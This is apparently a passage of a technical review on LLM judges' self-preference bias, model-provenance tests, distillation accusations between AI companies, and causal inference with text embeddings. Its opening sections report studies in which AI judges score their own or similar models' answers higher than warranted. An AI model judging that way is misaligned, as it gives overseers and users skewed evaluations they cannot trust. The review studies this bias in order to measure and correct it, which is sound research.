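Two controls suggest that the synonyms had not simply made the answers worse. Human raters found no difference in quality over 2,500 comparisons, and the same changes affected judges much less when they compared two other models' answers. Wording therefore has some effect on self-preference. The evidence that it works through recognition is weaker, because Mistral-Small improved most even though it had hardly ever identified its own answers before the changes.

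Mahbub and Feng expected a stronger disguise to work better, so they had each judge rewrite the competitor's answer in the judge's own style. Self-preference rose instead. They think that once both answers sound alike, the judge chooses the one whose conclusion it shares. The rewriting may also have weakened the competitor's explanations, since the human check covered only the synonyms. If they are right, changing the style cannot completely eliminate self-preference, because a judge has to use its beliefs about what is correct.

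*Edits to the judge's activations* are more direct but have been less precise. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B compare its own news summaries with those of GPT-3.5, and added a fixed vector to its activations as it did so. They built one vector from average differences in activations and another by optimisation. The table shows the percentage of decisions each vector changed when the judge was not told which model wrote each summary, with ordinary fine-tuning for comparison.

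| Method | Unjustified choices of its own summary | Justified choices of its own summary | Justified choices of the other summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-difference vector | 97 | 87 | 23 |
| Optimised vector | 97 | 47 | 50 |
| Fine-tuning | 49 | 11 | 8 |

A perfect correction would score 100, 0 and 0. The average-difference vector mostly pushed the judge towards the other summary, whether or not that summary was better. Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that self-preference may involve several directions or a non-linear code. Their edits show that changing the judge's activity can reverse its choices, but not that it has a separate mechanism for favouring itself.

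### Changing only the label

In all of these experiments, a judge's own answers differ from other answers in more than who wrote them. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed differences in writing style by having models select sentences instead of writing them. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 prewritten sentences, and repeated this 30 times. A simple classifier could still identify which model had chosen a set 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

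The models then scored all 300 sets from 1 to 7 without knowing who had chosen them. Seven of the ten gave their own sets higher average scores. Chae and colleagues adjusted for how strict each judge was and how good each model's sets were, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. The average advantage for a judge's own sets was then 0.003 points. With all ten judges included, the advantage was significant in the simplest analysis but not in one that let it vary between judges. It varied considerably, so some judges may still favour their own sets even though the average is near zero.

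A second experiment matched each judge's own sets with other models' sets that the judge had scored about equally. The judge saw each set twice, once presented as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model".

| True source | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by about 0.43 points, and the true source made almost no difference. The experimenters varied the label while keeping everything else the same, so the label caused the change. The near-zero effect of the true source is less informative, because matching on the judge's own blind scores would cancel any bias already in them. When the judges scored research proposals in the same way, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 on a 10-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

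This result concerns evaluations that reveal or claim authorship, as when a model revises its own draft. Most leaderboards hide authorship, but judges can still strongly favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, all eight judges did so. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges ranked it, and neither answer quality nor explicit knowledge of the author explained this. The results may differ from those for the story elements because medical answers make claims, and a judge is likely to agree with claims it made itself.

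### Training a model to resemble the judge

The experiments on self-preference vary who wrote an answer or the signs of who wrote it, but the original claim was about other models that resemble the judge. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) came closer to manipulating that resemblance in *Preference Leakage*. They trained copies of the same base model, the students, on 30,000 answers written by a teacher model, which was GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3. The teachers then judged the students against each other. The leakage score is 20% if, for example, each student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does. Since both teachers judge the same answers, a difference in quality between the students cannot produce the score by itself.

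For students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the average score was 24% with one base model and 28% with another. The score rose with the share of the teacher's text in the training data. It fell to 9% when the judges were other models from the same series as the teachers, and to 3% when they came from older series. The teachers could not reliably tell which answers came from their students, so explicit recognition probably doesn't explain the effect. When a third model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, which suggests that style accounts for much of the effect.

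Yet students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no leakage. This may be because the two teachers write alike, so that each resembles the other's student nearly as much as its own, but Li, Sun and colleagues did not test this. Training on a teacher's answers also passes on its opinions, formatting and mistakes, so the experiment shows that the training data affects the judgments, but not that similarity itself does.

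Chen and colleagues instead made the judge and its competitor more similar by fine-tuning the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same conversations. The two models then overrated their own answers by 2.1 and 1.1 percentage points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the developers' fine-tuned versions. This fits the idea that a judge favours its own answers less when the competing answers resemble them, though the new training may also have changed how well the models judge.

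In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four model families judge one another's answers, and no judge saw its own text. They compared different judges on the same family's answers, which controls for the quality of those answers. Qwen's judge gave Qwen answers 62.0% support, while the other judges gave them 54.4%. Yi's judge gave Yi answers 49.7%, against 42.1% from the others. The advantage is 7.6 points in both cases, although comparing only each judge's own scores had made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi not at all. The average advantage across the four families was 6.7 points.

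Text from a judge's own model family was about twice as predictable to it, measured by the average probability the judge assigned to each token. Adding predictability to the regression cut the family coefficient by 61%. The similarity of text embeddings did not predict the marks. Awuni and colleagues do not treat the 61% as the share of the effect that passes through predictability, because a common cause could make text both predictable and appealing. Adding a variable to this kind of regression can also shrink coefficients for purely mathematical reasons.

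### The path that remains untested

Similarity could raise a judge's marks by several routes, and each design addresses a different part of the graph.

| Design | What it isolates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting for accuracy (Goel) | No single path | Shared errors, style, answer quality |
| Another model's worse answer (Roytburg) | Authorship, apart from question difficulty | Favouritism towards similar models |
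| Synonyms (Mahbub and Feng) | Wording | Whether wording works through recognition |
| Edited activity (Barzdukas) | Control over the judge's choice | What the edited direction represents |
| Swapped labels (Chae) | Stated authorship | Bias in blind evaluations |
| Training on a judge's answers (Li, Sun) | Exposure to the judge's outputs | Which inherited property matters |

None of these studies changes how similar a candidate is to the judge while keeping the quality of its answers fixed. Awuni and colleagues propose a test that would do this by varying how predictable an answer is to the judge.

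Shared errors need a separate test, which could be based on CAPA. Researchers could prepare two sets of answers with the same accuracy, length and style, one with the same mistakes the judge makes and one with different mistakes. The judge would mark both sets twice, with and without an answer key. If the matching set scored higher only without the key, shared ignorance would explain the advantage. If the matching set still scored higher with the key, the judge would be rewarding similarity despite having the information to mark the answers correctly.

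## What do similar outputs reveal about a model's origin?

Two language models may give similar answers because one descends from the other, or because their developers trained them separately on similar data. Similarity alone is a poor guide to which happened. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, compared the model Pythia-1.4b with 13 others by counting how often their outputs contained the same tokens. Unrelated models scored between 0.49 and 0.65. One fine-tuned copy scored 0.77, but a model from a separate training run on nearly the same data scored 0.80. An earlier test based on such scores would have given a p-value of about 0.00001 for the two separate runs, wrongly indicating that they were related.

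Testing whether one model descends from another requires a trace that descendants inherit and that training on similar data cannot reproduce. Training usually leaves two such traces, one from the starting weights and one from the order of the training examples, because developers choose both at random.

### Comparing the weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests the null hypothesis that two models began from independent random weights. Models that did so count as independent even if they were trained on the same data, or if one learned only from the other's outputs.

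The test relies on hidden units having no natural order. Before training, units 1 and 3 get their weights from the same random distribution. The usual training methods then apply the same rule to every unit, so swapping the two units' starting weights would have produced the same network with those units swapped. The order of the trained units is therefore random, whatever the training data. A fine-tuned copy keeps this order, while a separately trained model has its own.

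Suppose three small models each have a layer of three hidden units, with two incoming weights per unit:

| Hidden unit | Model A | Model B, fine-tuned from A | Model C, trained separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0) | (3, 1) | (0, 3) |
| 2 | (0, 2) | (0, 3) | (−2, −1) |
| 3 | (−1, −1) | (−2, −1) | (3, 1) |

Model C has the same units as B in a different order, an extreme version of what similar training data might produce. The squared distances between units in the same position add up to 3 for A and B, and 51 for A and C.

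We can find out what distances chance would produce by putting A's units in all six possible orders, moving each unit's outgoing weights with it so that A's outputs never change. The distances to B are 3, 29, 31, 47, 51 and 53, and the distances to C are the same six numbers. A's real order gives the smallest distance to B (3), so p = 1/6, but the fifth smallest to C (51), so p = 5/6. Only B shows a sign of descent from A, even though B and C could give identical outputs.

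For real models, Zhu and colleagues sampled 99 random orders, so this permutation p-value cannot fall below 0.01. They also devised a faster test, which pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and correlates the pairing with the original order. If the models are independent, every pairing is equally likely, so a standard formula gives the p-value. They then combined the p-values from all layers.

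They tested 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture. These form 210 pairs, of which 69 are related and 141 unrelated. The faster tests gave extremely small p-values for all 69 related pairs, including Llama 2 and its descendant Llemma, even though Llemma had trained on another 750 billion tokens. A cut-off of 0.05 would wrongly flag about seven of the unrelated pairs on average, but the related pairs' p-values were so far below 0.05 that a much stricter cut-off would reduce these false alarms and still detect the related pairs. The method also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the company Mistral, was related to Llama 2-70B.

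Comparing the models' next-token predictions did not separate related pairs of models from separately trained pairs. For instance, CodeLlama's predictions differed more from those of its parent, Llama 2, than the predictions of two separately trained models differed from each other.

### When someone has altered the architecture

Anyone who copies a model can shuffle its hidden units afterwards, which would turn B into C without changing any outputs. The exact test would then probably miss the relationship. The test also requires both models to have the same architecture.

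Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test for layers in which each hidden unit multiplies two signals, called the gate and the up projection. They pair the units of two models by gate signal, then again by up signal, and measure how well the two pairings agree. Shuffling a model's units moves each unit's two signals together, so the pairings should still agree if the models are related.

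This robustness means giving up the exact guarantee. Reordering a model's units changes both pairings in the same way, so every reordered copy gets the same score, and the copies no longer show how much agreement to expect by chance. The pairings of unrelated models might also agree because the models learned the same things. For example, each might have a unit whose gate and up signals both respond to dogs.

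In practice, the scores behaved much like p-values, spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 for the 141 unrelated pairs and close to zero for all the related ones. As a stricter check, Zhu and colleagues trained two OLMo models on the same dataset with different starting weights and data orders. The exact tests gave no small p-values, but the robust test's score fell from 0.81 after 100 million tokens to 0.03 after 18 billion. With four checkpoints, this fall could be due to chance, or to shared features gradually making the pairings agree. A longer run would help distinguish these explanations.

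For models without gated layers, the researchers first train a gated layer to imitate the original layer. With this method, the score was 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ for GPT-2 and a fine-tuned version of it, and 0.36 for GPT-2 and the original GPT. The robust test can also identify which layers Meta probably used from Llama 3.1-8B to build the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. But neither test can distinguish a parent and its child from two children of the same parent.

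### Mapping models by their answers

Many companies let users see a model's answers but not its weights. Helm, Acharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space*, describe a way to compare such models. The *data kernel perspective space* is a map on which each model is a point, and researchers build it as follows:

1. Ask each of n models the same m questions, r times each.
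2. Use a separate embedding model to turn every answer into a vector.
3. Average the r vectors for each question, and put model i's averages in a table X̄ᵢ with one row per question.
4. Compute the distance between every two models:

   Dᵢⱼ = ‖X̄ᵢ − X̄ⱼ‖ / m

5. Use multidimensional scaling to find points z whose distances match these as closely as possible, by minimising

   Σᵢⱼ ( ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ − Dᵢⱼ )²

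6. Take the models for which an external variable, such as toxicity, is already known, and fit a rule that predicts it from position.

For example, suppose there are two questions and the embedding is a single number. Three models have average answers of (0, 0), (3, 4) and (6, 8). Their distances are 2.5, 2.5 and 5, so they fit on a line at 0, 2.5 and 5. A fourth model with answers (6, 7) is 0.5 from the third model and 2.1 from the second. A nearest-neighbour rule would therefore predict that the fourth model is as toxic as the third.

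The map is only an estimate because a model's answers to the same question can vary. Acharyya, Trosset and colleagues (2024) prove in *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space* that this estimate approaches the map of the models' true average answers if the variance of each model's answers, averaged over the questions, becomes small relative to r. The result also covers growing numbers of questions and models. It determines the map only up to rotation, reflection and shift, so the axes have no inherent meaning.

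Helm and colleagues extend this to prediction. As the numbers of questions and repeats grow, a rule fitted to estimated positions becomes as accurate as one fitted to the true positions. If the rule would approach the best of its kind when fitted to the true positions of more and more models, it also does so with estimated positions. But neither theorem guarantees that the true positions contain the information needed for the prediction. A model that always answers neutrally and one that alternates between praise and insults could have the same average vector, and so share a point on the map.

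In *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models*, Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues (2026) calculate how many answers are needed to map models accurately. Under their assumptions, the map's error approaches zero if n/√(mr) does, where n is the number of models, m is the number of questions and r is the number of times each question is repeated. With a fixed set of questions, r must grow faster than n² to meet this condition, so doubling the number of models requires more than four times as many repeats. In a test with Gemma-2-2b and two questions, the error stayed below their bound for every number of models they reported.

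### What a model's position can predict

Helm and colleagues made 550 versions of a Llama 2 chat model by adding a different sentence to each version's prompts. Half the sentences described the statistician R. A. Fisher's scientific work, and half described his support for eugenics. They built a map from the versions' answers to 100 questions about Fisher, then used it to predict how often each version would answer yes to another question, "Was RA Fisher great?". Predictions improved with more versions and more questions, but extra versions helped little when there were few questions.

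In a second experiment, they fine-tuned 50 copies of the model on questions and answers from a public website. They treated politics as "sensitive" and included some of it in the training data of 25 copies. Ten questions about politics were enough to separate the two groups fairly well. A score based on position also rose with the amount of sensitive data (Kendall's rank correlation 0.42).

Questions on topics absent from all the training data could also separate the groups, although it took about 50 of them to do so as well as ten political questions. Helm and colleagues suggest that sensitive and ordinary texts differ in how they use words in general, which affects answers on any topic. The researchers chose the training data, so the data caused the separation. But a downloaded model could be placed on the "sensitive" side of the map because its wording resembles a political forum's, even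 if it was never trained on the sensitive texts.

The third experiment used 58 existing models, including base models, fine-tuned versions and merged models. With enough questions, a model's nearest neighbour on the map predicted its toxicity and bias better than the average of its direct relatives did. A model's position on the map therefore provides useful information beyond its known family tree.

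This doesn't make position a cause of toxicity, because the researchers computed both from answers to the same kind of prompt. In the causal graph, training affects the answers, and the answers affect both position and the toxicity score. A model could be close to a toxic one because it descends from that model, because both were trained on the same abusive posts, or because both learned from the same teacher. The prediction could be equally accurate in all three cases, but a developer trying to make the model safer would need to know which one applied. Many of the 58 models were also related, so predictions might be worse for a model from a new family.

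### Using the order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues use the second random trace, the order of the training examples. Language models tend to remember recent examples better than earlier ones, and a fine-tuned copy inherits this pattern from the original model. If the developer shuffled the examples before training, there is no reason to expect the same pattern in a model from a separate run, even one trained on the same texts.

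Let tᵢ be the position of passage xᵢ in the original training order. The test statistic is the rank correlation

ρ( log p_suspect(xᵢ) − log p_reference(xᵢ), tᵢ )

where each p is the probability that a model gives to the passage. Subtracting the score of an independent reference model removes much of the variation between easy and difficult passages.

Suppose the differences for four passages, in training order, are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. The rank correlation is 0.8, but 4 of the 24 possible orders would give a correlation at least this high, so the p-value is 0.17. Real correlations are much smaller, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test uses more passages to detect them. A correlation of 0.01 is about 3 standard errors from zero with 100,000 passages and 10 with a million.

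The researchers applied the test to 41 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models and got p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or less in all but six cases. The three clearest failures were small Pythia models that had become much worse at predicting their original training data. The test also uncovered an apparent labelling error. A widely used Pythia model, supposedly trained on data without duplicates, showed traces of the training order of the dataset with duplicates (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰).

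The developer can test a suspect model without seeing its weights or probabilities. For one OLMo model, the test still gave p = 0.00016 when each probability was estimated from a single sampled token. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that a typical test costs about $179 at May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini. The developer needs a record of the order of its own training data, and outsiders can check the result only if the developer discloses part of that record.

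Testing a text without access to the model that wrote it is harder. One method searches the text for phrases from the training data and checks whether they come disproportionately from late in training. With Pythia, this took 1.28 million tokens to reach a median p-value of 0.025. A second method retrains copies of the original model on a reshuffled final portion of the data, then checks whether the original assigns the text a higher probability than the copies do. For very small models, 320 tokens were enough to reach p < 0.001, but the method lost its statistical power after fairly modest fine-tuning.

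### Disputes over distillation

All these experiments on training order involve models that inherited weights, but companies' recent public accusations are about distillation, where the student is trained only on the teacher's answers. The exact weight test cannot detect distillation because the teacher's answers don't depend on the order of its hidden units, so the student can't learn that order from them. The order of the training data might leave a faint trace in the answers, but Kuditipudi and colleagues did not test whether a student would inherit it. Subliminal learning is also unlikely to provide evidence of distillation between rival companies, because it mostly requires the teacher and student to share starting weights.

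In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic calls distillation generally legitimate, but objects to competitors violating its terms by using the method to copy capabilities. Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic also accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting about 28 million responses.

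The figures in these accusations count accounts, exchanges and responses, and do not measure how similar the models' outputs are. Account records are better evidence than similarity that a company obtained Claude's answers, because similarity could also come from Claude-written text on the public web. But account records don't measure how much the accused model learned from those answers. The estimand is the difference between the model's abilities and those it would have had without Claude's answers. Only the accused company could estimate this directly, by training another model without them.

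A sudden loss of access could provide indirect evidence of distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early signs that new defences have cut the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. If the accused companies' next models improved more slowly or resembled Claude less, that would fit the accusation, though the companies might have changed their data or methods at the same time.

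A provider could also plant a random trace in its model's answers. For each answer to a suspicious account, it could choose at random between two equally good wordings and record the choice. If a rival's model later favoured the chosen wordings over the rejected ones, similar training data could not explain the preference, because the choices were random. This would be strong evidence that the rival's model had learned from those answers, but it would not show how much they had improved it.

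## Can embeddings serve as variables in a causal study?

An embedding is a list of numbers, so researchers can use it in a causal study much as they would use age or income. The text it represents may contain a confounder (does including a theorem help a paper get accepted?) or the treatment (does a polite complaint get a faster reply?), or it may be the outcome (how does an AI tool change the notes that doctors write?).

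### Standing in for a confounder

Let T be 1 if a paper contains a theorem and 0 if it does not. Let Y(1) be 1 if reviewers would accept the paper with a theorem and 0 if they would reject it, and define Y(0) in the same way for the paper without one. The *average treatment effect* is

ATE = E[ Y(1) − Y(0) ]

Nobody can observe both outcomes for one paper. Comparing different papers is misleading because technical subjects call for more theorems and may also have different acceptance rates, which makes the subject a confounder. Even if nobody recorded the subject, the abstract usually reveals it. Veitch, Sridhar and Blei (2019), in *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference*, therefore put an embedding λ(W) of the words W in the confounder's place:

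ATE = E[ E[Y | T = 1, λ(W)] − E[Y | T = 0, λ(W)] ]

This is the earlier adjustment formula with the embedding in place of the developer variable. Suppose the embedding only separates theoretical papers from applied ones, and there are equal numbers of each.

| | Share with a theorem | Accepted with a theorem | Accepted without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | 80% | 40% | 30% |
| Applied | 20% | 20% | 10% |

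Overall, reviewers accept 36% of papers with theorems and 14% of those without, a gap of 22 percentage points. Within each group the gap is only 10 points, which is what the formula gives.

The formula holds only if the embedding keeps every confounding feature of the text. It also requires *overlap*, meaning that papers with and without theorems both occur at every value of the embedding, so that P(T = 1 | λ(W)) is never 0 or 1. If every theoretical paper had a theorem, we could not learn from the data how theoretical papers fare without one. The text must also contain the confounders. If famous laboratories write more theorems and also get more papers accepted, an embedding of the abstract may not capture a laboratory's fame.

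The embedding can still discard a lot of information. Veitch and colleagues prove that it only needs to preserve either the *propensity score*, P(T = 1 | W), or the expected outcomes with and without the treatment. They therefore trained BERT to simultaneously predict whether a paper has a theorem, predict whether it is accepted, and fill in missing words.

They applied this to 11,778 computer science papers, averaging the effect over the papers that had the treatment. Papers with theorems had an acceptance rate 21 percentage points higher before adjustment, and 16 or 18 points higher after it, depending on the estimator. Papers with fashionable words in the title, such as "deep" or "neural", had a rate 8 points higher before adjustment and 2 or 3 points lower after it.

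The true effects are unknown, so the researchers also simulated outcomes for the real abstracts. With a true effect of 0.06, the unadjusted estimate was 0.14, and adjusting for the adapted embeddings gave 0.07 or 0.09. Adjusting for standard BERT embeddings, without the extra training, gave −0.25 or −0.28, much further from the true effect than the unadjusted estimate.

Veitch and colleagues also used the same formula to study whether labelling an author as male changes a comment's score on the forum Reddit. An author's gender may affect what they write, so the text is a mediator, and adjusting for it gives only the direct effect of the label.

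### When the treatment is part of the text

Overlap is harder to achieve when the treatment is a property of the text, such as politeness. Gui and Veitch (2022) point out in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* that the full text reveals whether a complaint is polite, so the probability of politeness given the text is always 0 or 1.

A rich embedding has the same problem. Suppose it has two coordinates, one for how serious the complaint is and one for its tone, with 1 for polite and 0 for rude. For a polite complaint at (7, 1), the formula needs the average outcome of rude complaints at (7, 1), but there are none. A regression model will still produce a number by extrapolating. The problem gets worse as the embedding captures tone more accurately. If we drop the tone coordinate, polite and rude complaints both occur at seriousness 7, so we can compare them.

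Gui and Veitch replace the complaint's text with two predicted outcomes, one if the complaint were polite and one if it were rude. Under their causal graph, these predictions keep the text's confounding information and discard the parts that only reveal the tone. Gui and Veitch then estimate the propensity score from the two predictions.

They tested this on product reviews with simulated outcomes, in eight settings. The average bias was at most 0.11, compared with up to 0.56 for a method that used only the predicted outcomes. Their 95% confidence intervals were still too narrow, containing the true effect in 57% to 87% of simulations, but the other method's intervals contained it in at most 2%.

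Among real complaints to a US financial regulator, polite ones were 3.8 percentage points less likely to get a response within 15 days. After adjustment, politeness appeared to raise the probability by 20 percentage points. Because the reversal is so large, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the adjustment.

### GenAI-Powered Inference

*Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Imai and Nakamura, 2026) takes the embedding from the language model that produces the text. Its main example uses an earlier experiment, in which 1,886 people rated politicians' biographies from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), to test whether a military background raises the rating. As in the brain studies, random assignment alone cannot separate the properties of a text, because politicians with military experience may also differ in education or family life.

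The method, GenAI-Powered Inference (GPI), works as follows:

1. Have an open language model write the texts, or repeat existing ones word for word. Turn off random sampling, so that the model's internal representation R fully determines the text.
2. Record R, and label each text with T = 1 if it has the feature of interest.
3. Show the texts to randomly chosen people and record their responses, Y.
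4. Train a neural network to compress R into a smaller summary f(R), and to predict Y from f(R) separately for texts with and without the feature. Call the predictions μ₁ and μ₀.
5. Only then estimate the propensity score π from f(R).
6. Average the following over texts that were not used to fit the models:

   μ₁ − μ₀ + T(Y − μ₁)/π − (1 − T)(Y − μ₀)/(1 − π)

The last step is a form of *double machine learning*, which starts from the predicted difference and corrects it with the prediction errors. Suppose a military biography has predicted ratings of 60 and 55, an actual rating of 64, and a propensity score of 0.25. It contributes 5 + 4/0.25 = 21 to the average. If its propensity score were 0.01, it would contribute 405, so a few such texts could dominate the result. Poor overlap therefore makes estimates unstable even when estimation is still possible.

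Imai and Nakamura call f(R) the *deconfounder*. Once T is known, f(R) must predict the response as well as R does. Unlike the BERT methods, GPI does not train f(R) to predict the treatment, because that would tend to make it retain the information that destroys overlap.

The method rests on six assumptions:

- Each response depends only on the text that the person received.
- The researcher assigns the prompts at random.
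- The text determines whether the feature is present.
- The text also determines the confounding features, which have far fewer dimensions than the text.
- The feature and the confounding features are *separable*: one could change the feature and leave the others alone, and neither is a function of the other.
- The model's output is a deterministic function of R.

Separability is the most demanding of these assumptions. Military service can be added to or removed from a biography without changing the schooling, but it is hard to imagine making a text more courteous without making it more polite. In simulations with 4,000 generated biographies, GPI had less bias than the BERT methods when the features were separable, and its 95% intervals had close to the right coverage. When the treatment and the confounder were two overlapping topics, every method did badly. Propensity scores near 0 or 1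 can be a sign of this problem.

On the 5,291 real ratings, the methods gave very different answers:

| Method | Estimated effect on the rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPI | 4.9 | 1.9 to 8.6 |
| BERT, predicted outcomes only | −4.3 | −4.3 to −4.2 |
| BERT, with propensity scores | 45.7 | 33.7 to 57.7 |

With BERT, every propensity score was below 0.01 or above 0.99, which is a good reason to distrust its estimates. The GPI estimate is more plausible, but nobody knows the true effect. Only 362 ratings were of military biographies, and each biography received about four ratings on average, so these ratings probably cover fewer than 100 texts. An interval that treats the ratings as independent may therefore be too narrow. A biography also counted as military if it contained the word "veteran", which could include a veteran senator who never served in the military.

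The claim that R contains everything in the text holds for the vectors of all the tokens together, but Imai and Nakamura keep only the last token's vector, which has 4,096 numbers. They support this shortcut with simulations.

GPI can also adjust for a confounder in a text. In *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, Imai and Nakamura (2026) used 75,324 posts from the Chinese platform Weibo to estimate how the censorship of a post affects its author over the next four weeks, adjusting for the post's content. Censored users later posted less, and censors removed a larger share of their posts.

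Replacing R with an off-the-shelf embedding from Qwen3 gave broadly similar results, but with Sentence-BERT, censorship appeared to reduce later censorship. The choice of embedding can therefore reverse a study's conclusion. One check is to add a known confounder to the analysis separately, here the share of sensitive keywords in the post. If the embedding already captures the confounder, the estimate should barely change. The GPI estimates changed by 1% to 8%, while those from Sentence-BERT changed much more.

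### Why the coordinates matter

An embedding with hundreds of dimensions may keep all the confounders and still be hard to adjust for, because the researcher has to learn from limited data how the outcome and the treatment depend on it. Statisticians often make this easier by assuming *sparsity*, meaning that only a few coordinates matter. Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler (2025) argue in *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations* that this assumption is unjustified for learned representations. As the cat-and-dog networks showed, an invertible linear change to a representation need not affect a network's outputs, so training does not single out one set of coordinates.

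A rotation in two dimensions shows what goes wrong. Suppose the outcome depends only on the first coordinate, as f = z₁. Rotating the space by 45 degrees gives new coordinates

u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

In these coordinates, the same function is

f = (u₁ + u₂)/√2

The coefficients have changed from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71), so both coordinates now matter. All the information is still there, but the coefficients are no longer sparse. A function in which each coordinate contributes separately can also lose that additivity. For example, z₁² becomes u₁²/2 + u₁u₂ + u₂²/2, and the middle term depends on both coordinates together.

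This is a problem for the lasso, a regression method that favours coefficients of zero, and for random forests, which split the data on one coordinate at a time. Rotation does not affect how smooth a function is or how many dimensions the data really occupy, so points on a line stay on a line, even if it now runs diagonally.

Schulte and colleagues prove that neural networks can take advantage of these two stable properties. If a function has p inputs and s continuous derivatives, the error of the best general method shrinks with the sample size n at a rate of

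n^( −s/(2s + p) )

The errors of the outcome model and the propensity model are small enough for valid confidence intervals if both shrink faster than n^(−1/4). This requires p < 2s, where p is the number of inputs and s is the number of derivatives the functions have. With 1,024 inputs, the functions would need more than 512 derivatives. But the representations of chest X-rays in the experiments occupied only about 12 dimensions, so just over six derivatives would be enough. If the function also consists of simpler steps with few inputs each, the network's convergence rate depends on the hardest step rather than on the width of the representation. The theorem still requires overlap and a representation that retains enough information to remove the confounding.

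They tested the theory on movie reviews, with a simulated treatment and outcome that both depended on the review's sentiment. Double machine learning remained strongly biased with the lasso or random forests. It was roughly unbiased with ordinary linear regression, and its confidence intervals usually contained the true effect, though five simulations are too few to judge this well. When they made the confounding in the X-ray data more complicated, neural networks worked well and random forests failed again.

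### Rewriting the text

Researchers can ask a language model to rewrite a text and change only the feature of interest, instead of adjusting for everything else in the text. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to study reward models, which score answers during the training of language models. But rewrites usually change more than intended. For instance, GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever the instruction.

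Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for a positive tone and 1 point for clean spelling:

| Version | Tone | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Negative | Yes | 0 |
| Rewrite | Positive | No | 3 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Negative | No | 1 |

Comparing the original with the rewrite gives an effect of 3, because it includes the corrected typos. Reber and colleagues instead compare the two rewrites, which gives the correct effect of 2. If Re(y, w) is a rewrite of answer y with tone w (1 for positive, 0 for negative) and R is now the reward, their estimate for an originally negative answer is

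R( Re(y, 1) ) − R( Re( Re(y, 1), 0 ) )

They prove that the average of such differences is unbiased if the unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the reward is additive with the effect of tone. If the language model writes longer answers when it makes them positive, and the reward model gives longer answers higher scores, the second rewrite will not remove the bias.

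A reward model can score any rewrite immediately, but a newly rewritten social media post has no human responses yet. *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (Guo, Marmarelis and colleagues, 2024) trains a model on the responses to the original posts and uses it to predict responses to rewritten ones, such as angrier versions. This assumes that the rewritten posts are similar enough to posts people have responded to.

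To help with this, they train the model's representation so that a classifier cannot distinguish original posts from rewritten ones. This gave more accurate estimates than the baselines on three partly simulated datasets. But if anger is the main difference between the two sets of posts, the training may remove the feature whose effect the researchers want to measure. Guo and colleagues also advise checking each type of rewrite for unintended changes.

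### When the outcome is a text

If a hospital introduces an AI tool for writing medical notes, Y(1) and Y(0) are documents, and subtracting one document from another has no clear meaning. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Outcomes*, point out that the difference between two embeddings doesn't reveal what changed either. A researcher needs a function g that gives each text a score, such as its formality. The effect is then

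θ(g) = E[ g(Y(1)) − g(Y(0)) ]

If we read the notes to find the feature that differs most between the two groups, then test it on those same notes, we can easily get a false positive. Suppose there are 1,000 possible features and the tool affects none of them. About 50 will still differ significantly at the 5% level by chance, so the most striking one will almost certainly be significant. On new notes, it would be significant only about 5% of the time.

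If the researcher chooses the score after seeing which doctors used the tool, a doctor's score depends on which other doctors used it, so the potential outcomes Y(1) and Y(0) no longer have fixed scores.

*Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text* (Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal, 2025) solves both problems by splitting the sample. The paper demonstrates this on 200 abstracts of econometrics papers that a team member had sorted by personal interest. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro received the labels for half the abstracts and predicted the labels for the other half. It was right 86% of the time, compared with 71% for always guessing the larger group. None of 10,000 random shuffles of the labels gave as large an improvement, so the two groups clearly differed.

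Next, Gemini used the first half to propose themes, such as a focus on causal effects, each with a scale from 0 to 3. A different team member scored the second half by hand. Splitting the sample protects against chance findings, but not against a model that applies a theme incorrectly. In their example, a model might count texts about boats as texts about cars, so the difference between the groups would actually be in how many texts are about boats.

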